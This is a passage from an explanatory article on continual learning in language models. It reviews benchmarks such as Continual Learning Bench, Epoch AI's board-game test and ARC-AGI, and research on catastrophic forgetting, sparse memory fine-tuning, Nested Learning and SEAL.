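Sewon Min and colleagues found evidence for this in 2022. They gave models examples with random labels, so that a glowing film review might be marked "negative", and on many classification tasks the models did almost as well as with the right labels. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing the models what kind of task it was. But in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels consistently, so that "negative" always meant a good review. Small models largely ignored the reversal, while the largest ones followed it. They are very unlikely to have learned that rule in training, since it contradicts what the words normally mean.

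Large models can therefore get new information from their context and use it even when it conflicts with their habits. The remaining dispute is mainly about how long the effect must last and where the system must keep the information. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa of the University of California, Berkeley, defines continual learning as learning that happens during use, needs few examples and remains stable over long periods. His definition doesn't mention weights, so a system could meet it through its context, an external memory or changes to the network, as long as its later work benefits from its earlier work. Applying this definition seems a better way to settle the dispute than arguing over the word "learning", because an experimenter can check whether a system meets it.

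### Continual Learning Bench

Most tests of language models can't detect such learning because their problems are unrelated. Asawa, who has taken difficult mathematics competitions, points out that solving the first problem in one doesn't make the second much easier. For *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues therefore designed six sequences of related problems. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can discover while working but could not know from training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

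The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved when it simply kept its whole history in context. The percentages follow from the totals in the paper.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes during the run | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | Obscure column names, and that electronics prices are in cents while others are in dollars | A migration halfway through moves or splits some of the data | 25% |
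| Repairing software | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | A different project after nine repairs | 23% |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | A fixed set of 13 channels that are often silent | More channels become active in two stages | 24% |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Traits that predict survival across five studies | Each study has its own variables and biases | 7% |
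| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed, exploitable habits of three opponents | The opponent changes four times, and two opponents return | 3% |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates for groups of products and shops | The shop whose data is visible, and some irrelevant columns | 71% |

A strong model might do well on these tasks from the start, so a high score doesn't prove that a system learned. The researchers therefore run each system twice, once letting it keep what it has accumulated and once resetting it after every problem. The learning gain is the difference between the two scores.

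In the database task, a system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of queries used, and a wrong answer scores nothing. If a system needs nine queries to answer correctly without experience but only three with it, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

To compare tasks with different scoring, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

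share of possible gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 points with experience and 8.20 without on 40 database questions worth up to one point each. It therefore gained 13.85 of the 31.80 points still available, or about 44 per cent. A weak system has more room to improve, so a large gain does not mean that its work is good. For this reason, the researchers also report the scores and the cost.

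The best average across all six tasks was 25.4 per cent, from Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. Without the furniture sales task, that average falls to about 16 per cent.

The paper also compares this plain method with several kinds of memory. With a notepad, the model keeps notes that the software inserts at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant. ACE updates a "playbook" after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows.

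| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE | 8.6% | not tested |
| Coding agent with compaction | 14.6% (Codex) | 23.9% (Claude Code) |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is true of the notepad and of ACE, which cost about $63 for a run of all six tasks, against $18 for GPT-5.4 with plain context. Mem0 had lower scores than plain context with the same model but gained as much. In late November 2026, Mem0 was ahead of plain context on gain on the project's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, whose averages differ slightly from the paper's. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, and Codex completed each task only once in most cases.

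The notepad's effect depended heavily on the task. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the highest gain of any system on furniture sales, about 75 per cent of what was possible. In poker, it won about 1.7 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) less per hand than Sonnet 4.6 did without memory, because its notes on its opponents made it play worse.

Models commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The database migration tests this. Asawa says the models are told that a migration has happened, so they only need to work out which of their old facts still hold. He suspects that written notes can make this harder, because a model may be confident in what it has already written down, but he says he would have to study particular failures to be sure.

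Models could also revise their conclusions too readily. In one sales task, an agent concluded that its forecast for king-size bed frames in New York was too high, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it concluded that this was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 in four years. An intermediate forecast would have been more sensible. In the disease task, an agent had relevant evidence from earlier studies by the fifteenth problem, but concluded that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to some other study and submitted the same survival figures for all of them.

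To separate these issues, the researchers looked at the first problem after each change, when a system has only older experience to rely on, and then at the later ones. GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on the first problems. It adapted to each new situation but carried little over from the last. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried knowledge over best but adapted more slowly.

These results are for models from the first months of 2026. On 25 November the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. It also had no human scores, though Snorkel AI, which helped to build the test, was working on them for some tasks. Without human scores, nobody can tell whether 25 per cent is far below what a competent person would manage in 12 or 40 problems.

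A different test with almost the same name, CL-bench, comes from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University. It gives a model a text about something invented, such as a fictional legal system, and then sets tasks that depend on the text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, describes this as learning from context. CL-bench tests whether a model can use new material it is given, but doesn't measure improvement over a series of problems.

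### Practising a board game

Epoch AI built a test of learning from experience around *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose the game because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it requires little spatial reasoning. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models get the rules, can look up cards, and keep notes as they play.

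The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), supported Patel's view. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve across 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. They scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The models kept repeating basic mistakes. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards per round. The models also experimented very little. They could build a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst, but each model used one type of deck in at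 least half of its practice games, and sometimes in all of them.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This result closely resembles Patel's example of the pupils with notes. However, a later guide with more exact steps helped more, so the quality of the first guide was part of the problem.

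Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains the current method, which includes a control the researchers added at the end of July. A model plays ten times, knowing that only the last two playthroughs count, and its score is the better of those two. In the control, it plays only twice and has to do its best immediately. The difference between the two scores is its learning score. For example, a model that achieves 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of three objectives.

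In July 2026 the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, nearly a quarter of all those in the game, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes the change to better notes, and more capable models also wrote better notes. Patel's claim that users are stuck with the abilities a model has out of the box is therefore no longer true of this game, at least for the best models.

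Humans played under similar conditions from mid-July to mid-August. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its researchers' personal and professional contacts, paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and asked them not to use the internet. Two dropped out early. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the leading models scored higher on average than the median human and occasionally matched the best player.

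How much people and models learned is harder to compare. People can't forget eight playthroughs and start again, so the researchers compared each person's last two playthroughs with the first two. People knew that the early games didn't count and might have played them carelessly, which would exaggerate their learning, but the researchers saw no sign of this in the records. The test's page no longer includes the detailed human results, only the average and the top score. The 13 participants came from the researchers' own circles, so they are not a representative sample.

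Astra's first results were so good that they led to a change in the test. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the researchers, reports that Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. The card let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card without realising its full potential, and the best human player had found the same trick.

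On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it. Epoch AI wanted to measure broad learning, and a single trick is little evidence of that. It also checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card. The ban is reasonable for this purpose, but finding a winning trick that others have missed is a good way to master a game, and people would usually credit a human player for it.

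Epoch AI had also paid Generality Labs, an independent auditor, to examine the original version of the test. The auditor called it "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark but was less satisfied with it as a test of continual learning. It thought the way the test handled notes and compaction prevented models from showing what they could do, and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested turning off notes or compaction to see how much each contributed.

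Epoch AI addressed this with the two-playthrough control, which is an imperfect substitute because the short runs still allow notes and compaction, though less of each. It refused to make models reorganise their notes or to warn them before each compaction, because it considers managing notes and coping with unannounced compaction part of the ability being tested. It had tried 18 playthroughs, but the extra practice made little difference and cost too much. It accepts that the test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn, but says it wants to know how they perform "out of the box".

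Both sides have a point, and they are measuring different things. Epoch AI's version suits someone deciding whether to use a model as it comes. Testing whether a model with fixed weights could ever learn like an employee requires giving it the best notebook available, which nobody had done as of July.

### The limits of keeping everything in text

The largest Claude context windows hold a little over 600,000 words. An employee who reads, writes and hears 10,000 words on an average working day would fill one in about three months, not counting images or sound, but Patel wanted to compare a model with a video editor after six months. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 poker hands, so it doesn't test whether plain context would keep its advantage over thousands of tasks. Asawa raises this question himself and expects methods that change the weights to do better in the long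 run.

A longer window isn't always an advantage. In Epoch AI's board game, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower when the software compacted its context at 250,000 tokens than when it did so with the window nearly full, while GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with the earlier compaction. Willison thinks, however, that with Astra OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long contexts.

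Compaction keeps the context within its length limit by discarding information, and the model has to judge what to keep before it knows what it will need. Patel often saw Claude Code undo an improvement because it had lost information this way. In a board game, the model can rediscover what it lost by playing again, but a customer may not be willing to explain something a second time.

Lessons that a model learns through text also stay in that text. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, but a correction in one conversation doesn't carry over to the others. Patel thinks that a model that learned on the job could combine the experience of all its copies, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Notes can combine experience only on a small scale. A firm can share one file among all its agents, but would probably not want to share it with competitors.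 Each agent also has to reread the relevant parts whenever it starts work, and the more agents add to the file, the sooner somebody has to shorten it.

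## Learning by changing the model's weights after release

A lesson stored in a model's weights takes up no room in the context window. Developers know how to store lessons this way, but they do not simply train a released model on each day's experience. The main technical reason is that training on new material damages abilities the model already has.

### How a network forgets

A network with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. It predicts the price of posting a parcel with the formula

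price = *a* + *b* × abroad,

where "abroad" is 1 for a foreign address and 0 for a domestic one. The correct prices are £8 abroad and £6 at home. Both weights start at zero. After each example, the training algorithm takes half of the error and adds it to every weight that the example uses.

Task A consists of foreign parcels. The first prediction is £8 too low, so the algorithm adds 4 to both weights, and the network then gets the foreign price right. Task B consists of domestic parcels. The network predicts £4, which is £2 too low, so *a* rises to 5, then to 5.5, and approaches 6. Domestic parcels don't use *b*, so *b* doesn't change. But foreign parcels also use *a*, so every correction to the domestic price makes the foreign price worse.

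| Stage | *a* | *b* | Domestic price | Foreign price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| After task A | 4 | 4 | £4 | £8 |
| One step into task B | 5 | 4 | £5 | £9 |
| Two steps into task B | 5.5 | 4 | £5.50 | £9.50 |
| End of task B | 6 | 4 | £6 | £10 |
| After training on both kinds of parcel together | 6 | 2 | £6 | £8 |

The last row shows that the network could store both prices. Training on domestic parcels alone didn't lead the algorithm to that solution, because no example showed the error in the foreign price. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them serve several skills, so an update that improves one skill can damage another in the same way. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. People forget too, but they don't usually lose old knowledge just because they learn something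 new, as *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out.

To measure forgetting, researchers retest a model on every earlier task after each new one. One common measure, backward transfer, is the average of

score on an earlier task now − score on that task just after learning it.

A negative result means that new learning has damaged old skills, and a positive one means that it has improved them, as when learning Spanish helps with Italian learned earlier.

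Language models do forget in this way. Hou and colleagues review a study of models with one to seven billion weights, which found that successive rounds of fine-tuning reduced knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that the larger models lost more. Another study found that training on one new task after another also weakened instruction following and the effects of safety training. But some of the loss may be superficial. Other researchers found that models sometimes kept the knowledge but stopped applying it properly to the task, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

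### Stability and plasticity

Freezing every weight would prevent forgetting completely, but the model would learn nothing. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which is keeping old abilities, and plasticity, which is being able to gain new ones. One method, elastic weight consolidation, tries to strike a balance by minimising

error on the new task + λ × Σ importance × (change in weight)²,

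where the importance of a weight depends on how much earlier tasks relied on it, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills.

In the parcel example, suppose the error is squared, both weights have an importance of 1, and λ is 1. Training on domestic parcels then stops when *a* reaches 5, which gives prices of £5 and £9, each wrong by £1. A larger λ makes the foreign price more accurate and the domestic one less accurate, and a smaller λ does the reverse. Training with this penalty cannot get both prices right, because the penalty restrains each weight separately and has no term for how a lower *b* could make up for a higher *a*.

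A network that keeps training can also lose its plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that standard methods gradually become worse at learning new tasks, until a deep network learns no better than a shallow one. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), used thousands of tasks in which a network had to tell apart two kinds of picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Forgetting doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers tested the network on the task it had just practised.

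The network loses plasticity partly because many of its units stop responding to anything. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values during ordinary training. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, but these can compute only weighted sums, like the parcel formula, and most interesting problems require more.

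These experiments used image classifiers and simulated agents, so they don't show how many years of daily updates a large language model could take. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) thinks that, in retrospect, the field concentrated on the wrong problems. He does note a growing sense that the gap between people and AI is especially large in continual learning.

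### Cost, privacy and testing

Even if developers could prevent forgetting, daily training would be expensive. A provider can serve the same weights to millions of people, but adapting them to each customer would require separate copies, or at least separate additions to the weights. Training one model on everyone's data avoids this, but the model might then reveal one customer's private documents to another. Removing a document's influence from billions of weights is also much harder than it is for a user to delete a note.

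Developers also test a model before they release it, and a model that keeps changing soon differs from the one they tested. In a 2026 column for Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan imagines a law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes. The model could become very good at finding loopholes for criminals, and tests before release would not have shown this. Regulators who use the computing power spent on training as a rough guide to capability could also overlook a small model that improved greatly in use. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, many methods for making models behave as people want assume a single model that doesn't change.

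### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the parcel network trains on both kinds of parcel during task B, it learns the correct prices. Researchers can replay a stored sample of the old data, imitations generated by a model, or the network's stored internal responses to the old data. Storing these responses takes less space than storing the data itself and reveals less about the people in it.

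Replay can work well when developers extend pre-training. Hou and colleagues describe experiments on models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. Including a little old text and carefully controlling how far each step moved the weights kept the loss of performance on the original material close to negligible.

Rehearsal is less suitable for learning on the job. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the more experience a model has, the more it has to rehearse. The model also has to preserve behaviour it learned at every stage of its training. A firm that downloads a model usually doesn't have the original training data, so it has to find a substitute.

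### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, try to avoid the interference by changing very few weights. They replace one layer of a small language model with a memory layer containing a million slots. For each token, the network finds the best-matching slots and blends their contents. A new fact can therefore go into slots that most other text never uses.

Training all the slots that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of them help with general matters such as grammar. The researchers therefore rank the slots with a formula from document search:

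score = share of current use × log[ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)].

The background consists of 1,000 random batches of ordinary text. Suppose that one slot accounts for 2 per cent of current use but appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1) = 0, so training does not change it. Another slot accounts for only 0.5 per cent of current use but appears in just nine background batches. Its score is 0.005 × log(100.1), or about 0.023, so the algorithm gives this one priority. In the main experiment it changed 500 slots at each step, but far fewer were often enough. For example, the model needed only 25 to learn the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*.

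The model, with 1.3 billion weights, learned 1,000 quiz facts one after another, each in many different wordings. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, lowered its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated factual questions, by 89 per cent. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, lowered it by 71 per cent. Sparse memory fine-tuning lowered it by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

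Lin and colleagues used a different training algorithm for the sparse method than for the other two, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. They report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same algorithm. The plain model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions to begin with, so the large percentage losses are small in absolute terms.

A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to already pretrained models. It again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their ability to solve school mathematics problems. But both projects mainly taught models facts, which a model can already look up in a store outside its weights. Lin and colleagues say they ultimately want agents that get better at programming with experience, where looking things up may not help much. They have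 not yet shown that their method can produce such agents.

### Temporary changes and different speeds

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single problem. For a puzzle with a few solved examples, the software can rotate and reflect the examples to make more, train the model briefly on all of them, and use it to generate an answer. The software usually restores the original weights afterwards. This prevents lasting damage but also discards what the model learned, so test-time training is a form of adaptation rather than lasting learning.

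In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose an architecture whose parts learn at different speeds. In their view, an ordinary language model has only two speeds. Its attention responds to every new token, while the blocks that hold most of its long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. They replace these blocks with a chain of blocks, each updated on its own schedule. A block with an interval of *C* adds up the corrections to its weights and applies them together once every *C* tokens.

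If one block updates every 500 tokens and another every 5,000, a few pages about tax law may overwrite what the faster block learned from an earlier recipe, but the slower block can retain some of it. Slower blocks can also influence the faster blocks' starting values, so lost knowledge can partly return. In one version, the faster blocks reset to these values at the end of each text, so lasting learning depends on the slower blocks.

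Behrouz and colleagues adapted two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with about 3 and 8 billion weights, to this design. The models learned to sort text, such as questions from bank customers, into categories that arrived in stages. They did better than models that used ordinary in-context learning or elastic weight consolidation. In another test, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. When an ordinary model learned one language after the other, its performance dropped sharply. A model with three additional memory levels did almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately.

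The complete architecture, called Hope, also includes a component that learns how to change itself. The researchers trained versions of Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights. These beat ordinary models of the same size on average in tests of language and common sense, but were worse at finding details in a text, scoring 41.9 against 67.3 in one test. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, and they regard it as a natural result of compressing experience into a network of limited size.

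### A model that writes its own training notes

In all these methods, people decide how to turn new material into training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which the model does part of this job. The researchers compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook.

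The model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications. The software trains the model on the passage and the notes, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the notes lead to better answers, an outer training loop makes the model more likely to write similar notes. The researchers used 50 passages in each of two rounds. For each passage, the model wrote five sets of notes, the software tested each set three times, and the outer loop trained the model on the best.

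The test used a model with seven billion weights, 200 new passages and 974 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before any reward | 39.7% | 41.0% |
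| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after training with rewards | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Training on the model's notes helped a good deal, and rewards made the notes better. With one passage at a time, these improved notes led to only about seven more correct answers than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. When asked to rewrite each passage in several ways, the model scored 49.4 per cent without any reward training, more than SEAL achieved with its original instructions. Rewards then raised this to 55.6 per cent. The passages were simple enough for the model to understand fully when it could see them, so putting the text in the context window would still have been the better way to get answers.

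The second experiment used visual puzzles from Chollet's ARC collection and a model with one billion weights. The model filled in a form instead of writing notes. The form specified how to rotate, resize or repeat the examples, how large the training steps should be, and how long to train. The software then ran test-time training with these settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) observes that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, including its harness, but that SEAL only lets it supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure.

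After practising on 11 puzzles, the model filled in five forms for each of eight new ones, and 29 of these 40 attempts (72.5 per cent) gave the right answer. Without reward training, 20 per cent of attempts succeeded, and with in-context learning alone the model solved nothing. The 72.5 per cent is a share of attempts, though Matthan's column reports it as over 70 per cent of the puzzles. Settings chosen by people solved all eight puzzles, partly because the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. Eight puzzles chosen this way are weak evidence of how the method would do on ARC as a whole.

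Zweiger and colleagues also tested forgetting by updating the model on eight passages in turn and retesting it on the earlier ones after each update. Performance on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, and the researchers suggest penalising notes that damage older knowledge.

The method is slow because the software has to train and test a model to judge each set of notes, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end chips. People also have to provide questions and answers for every passage, which employees don't get in a normal working day. The researchers propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its input.

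### Sutton and Javed's case for continual learning

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he complains that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning was continual. In his view, animals and people always learn as they act, and it is strange for a machine to learn in one phase and work in another. He thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

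Sutton and Javed, his former student, left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his view that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs new ideas. They want agents to learn from their own experience as they act, and hope eventually to run one on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

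Sutton and Javed's main argument is the big world hypothesis, which Javed explained in a 2023 talk summarised by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023). According to the hypothesis, the world is vastly larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent cannot represent the best way to behave in every situation. It has to use approximations and keep updating them as its circumstances change. For example, a courier can't memorise the traffic in every city, but can learn which streets are slow this month in one district. Sutton and Javed also think that synthetic training data is "a big mistake", because a simulator, like the agent, is much simpler than the world.

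*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that the hypothesis also holds for larger networks, because an agent is part of its environment and is therefore limited whatever its capacity. But the hypothesis doesn't show that the updates must go into the weights. A model could store what it learns elsewhere, just as the courier could write the slow streets in a notebook.

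According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. His published work with Dohare and colleagues supports a different claim, that the method preserves plasticity. The method resets little-used units, which would not have saved the foreign parcel price, because the network lost that price through a weight that both tasks used. Another of Sutton's ideas seems more relevant. In the design described by Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the system learns a separate step size for each weight. It could in principle take small steps with weights that old skills depend on and larger steps with others, but this would have to work in a large model before it could be called a cure.

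The word "curable" also fits awkwardly with the big world hypothesis. If the world is always too large for the agent, the agent can't keep everything. In a monograph summarised in Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, researchers at Rice and Stanford accept this and argue that a system has to forget some information to keep learning. A cure would therefore have to mean that an agent forgets what it no longer needs. The parcel network instead lost a price that was still correct and that it had room to keep.

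### Leaving the retraining to developers

Developers can instead keep doing the training and release new versions often, which is enough for information that changes only every few years. They can collect experience from many users, remove private or malicious material, and mix in old data to limit forgetting. They can also test each update before anybody uses it and discard it if it has gone wrong.

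Updating a shared model's weights works best for knowledge that everybody needs. For facts about a single firm, such as its financial year, the developer would still rely on notes, which may not be enough to teach a skill like video editing. A firm can also fine-tune its own copy of a model, but it is then responsible for testing that copy and limiting what it forgets.

More frequent releases make the two positions harder to tell apart. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a program for writing code, described training their autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted, and releasing new versions several times a day. The model is specialised, not a general assistant, and engineers designed and ran the process. But users would still see it improve from use within days.

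The evidence suggests that the leading general models in late 2026 have fixed weights. Anthropic has promised not to update a released model's weights, which rules out daily learning in the Claude models it offers to programmers. Matthan writes that AI companies have not yet released models that update themselves. He thinks they eventually will, and guesses that safety concerns are holding them back. His column is not a survey of developers, and a company could be testing such a model privately. SEAL, Nested Learning and sparse memory fine-tuning are research projects, and Zweiger, Behrouz, Lin and their colleagues tested them on models with at most about eight billion weights.

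## Adapting to unfamiliar environments in the ARC-AGI tests

A model with fixed weights can work out something new during a single task, and the ARC-AGI tests measure how well it does this. The first version came from puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation has since released two harder versions.

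### Puzzles that nobody can revise for

Chollet gave every puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 its own rule and only a few examples, to rule out skill that comes from stored knowledge or long practice.

Each example consists of two grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Suppose a blue ring gains a yellow centre in one example, and in another a red square outline gains one while an open red line stays the same. The rule is to fill closed shapes with yellow. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. This requires some idea of objects, and of inside and outside, but no factual knowledge or language.

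ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

AI systems performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning first also scored low, no matter how much text they were trained on. Models that reasoned step by step did much better, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached nearly 80 per cent in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

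ARC-AGI-2 initially brought scores back to almost zero. At its launch, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3 per cent, eWeek reported. By December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In the foundation's 2026 competition, where systems run without internet access, four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. The winners scored 91.25 per cent, according to their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The previous year's winner scored 24 per cent.

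Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. Models receive the grids as numbers, and when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred correctly to "Green (3)". *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers could have a model invent millions of puzzles of this type, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, until hardly anything in the real test is new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. The colour code does not prove this, because many of the puzzles are public and a model could have picked up the code from the internet without any special training.

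### A game without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start, but outside a test people usually have to find information themselves. The new version therefore consists of games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

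One of the public games is cd82. The foundation keeps its longer name private because it might give away the goal. A new player sees a 64 by 64 grid with a container in it and a pattern at the top left, and nothing explains what the controls do. By trying them, the player learns that one button turns the container and another dips it in paint. The player then has to guess how these actions relate to the pattern. The pattern is a target, which the player reproduces by turning the container the right way and then dipping it. If the guess is right, the level ends and another begins.

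Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that pressing buttons at random occasionally completes it (in the game ls20, the chance is 1 in 355). Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so players who got through by luck soon get stuck. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, including green for "go", so that players would recognise as little as possible. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

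Of the 135 games, 110 are private. ARC Prize uses 55 of these to test commercial models and the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics, which limits how much practising on the public games can help.

### How the scoring works

A system could finish some games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions it takes. For one level,

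level score = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others. (The formula as printed squares the limit too, which would allow 132 per cent, but the paper's text gives the highest level score as 115 per cent.)

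Later levels count for more. In the paper's five-level example, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, which makes 15 in total. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×1 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) ÷ 15 = 7 ÷ 15,

or about 47 per cent. Without finishing the last level it could never score more than 67 per cent, however few actions it used. The overall score is the average across all the games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when it could earn at most 4 per cent for that level anyway.

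The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public who attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

The human standard is therefore higher than it sounds. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, and a game can be in the test even if eight of its ten players failed to finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would score 100 per cent.

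### How earlier models failed

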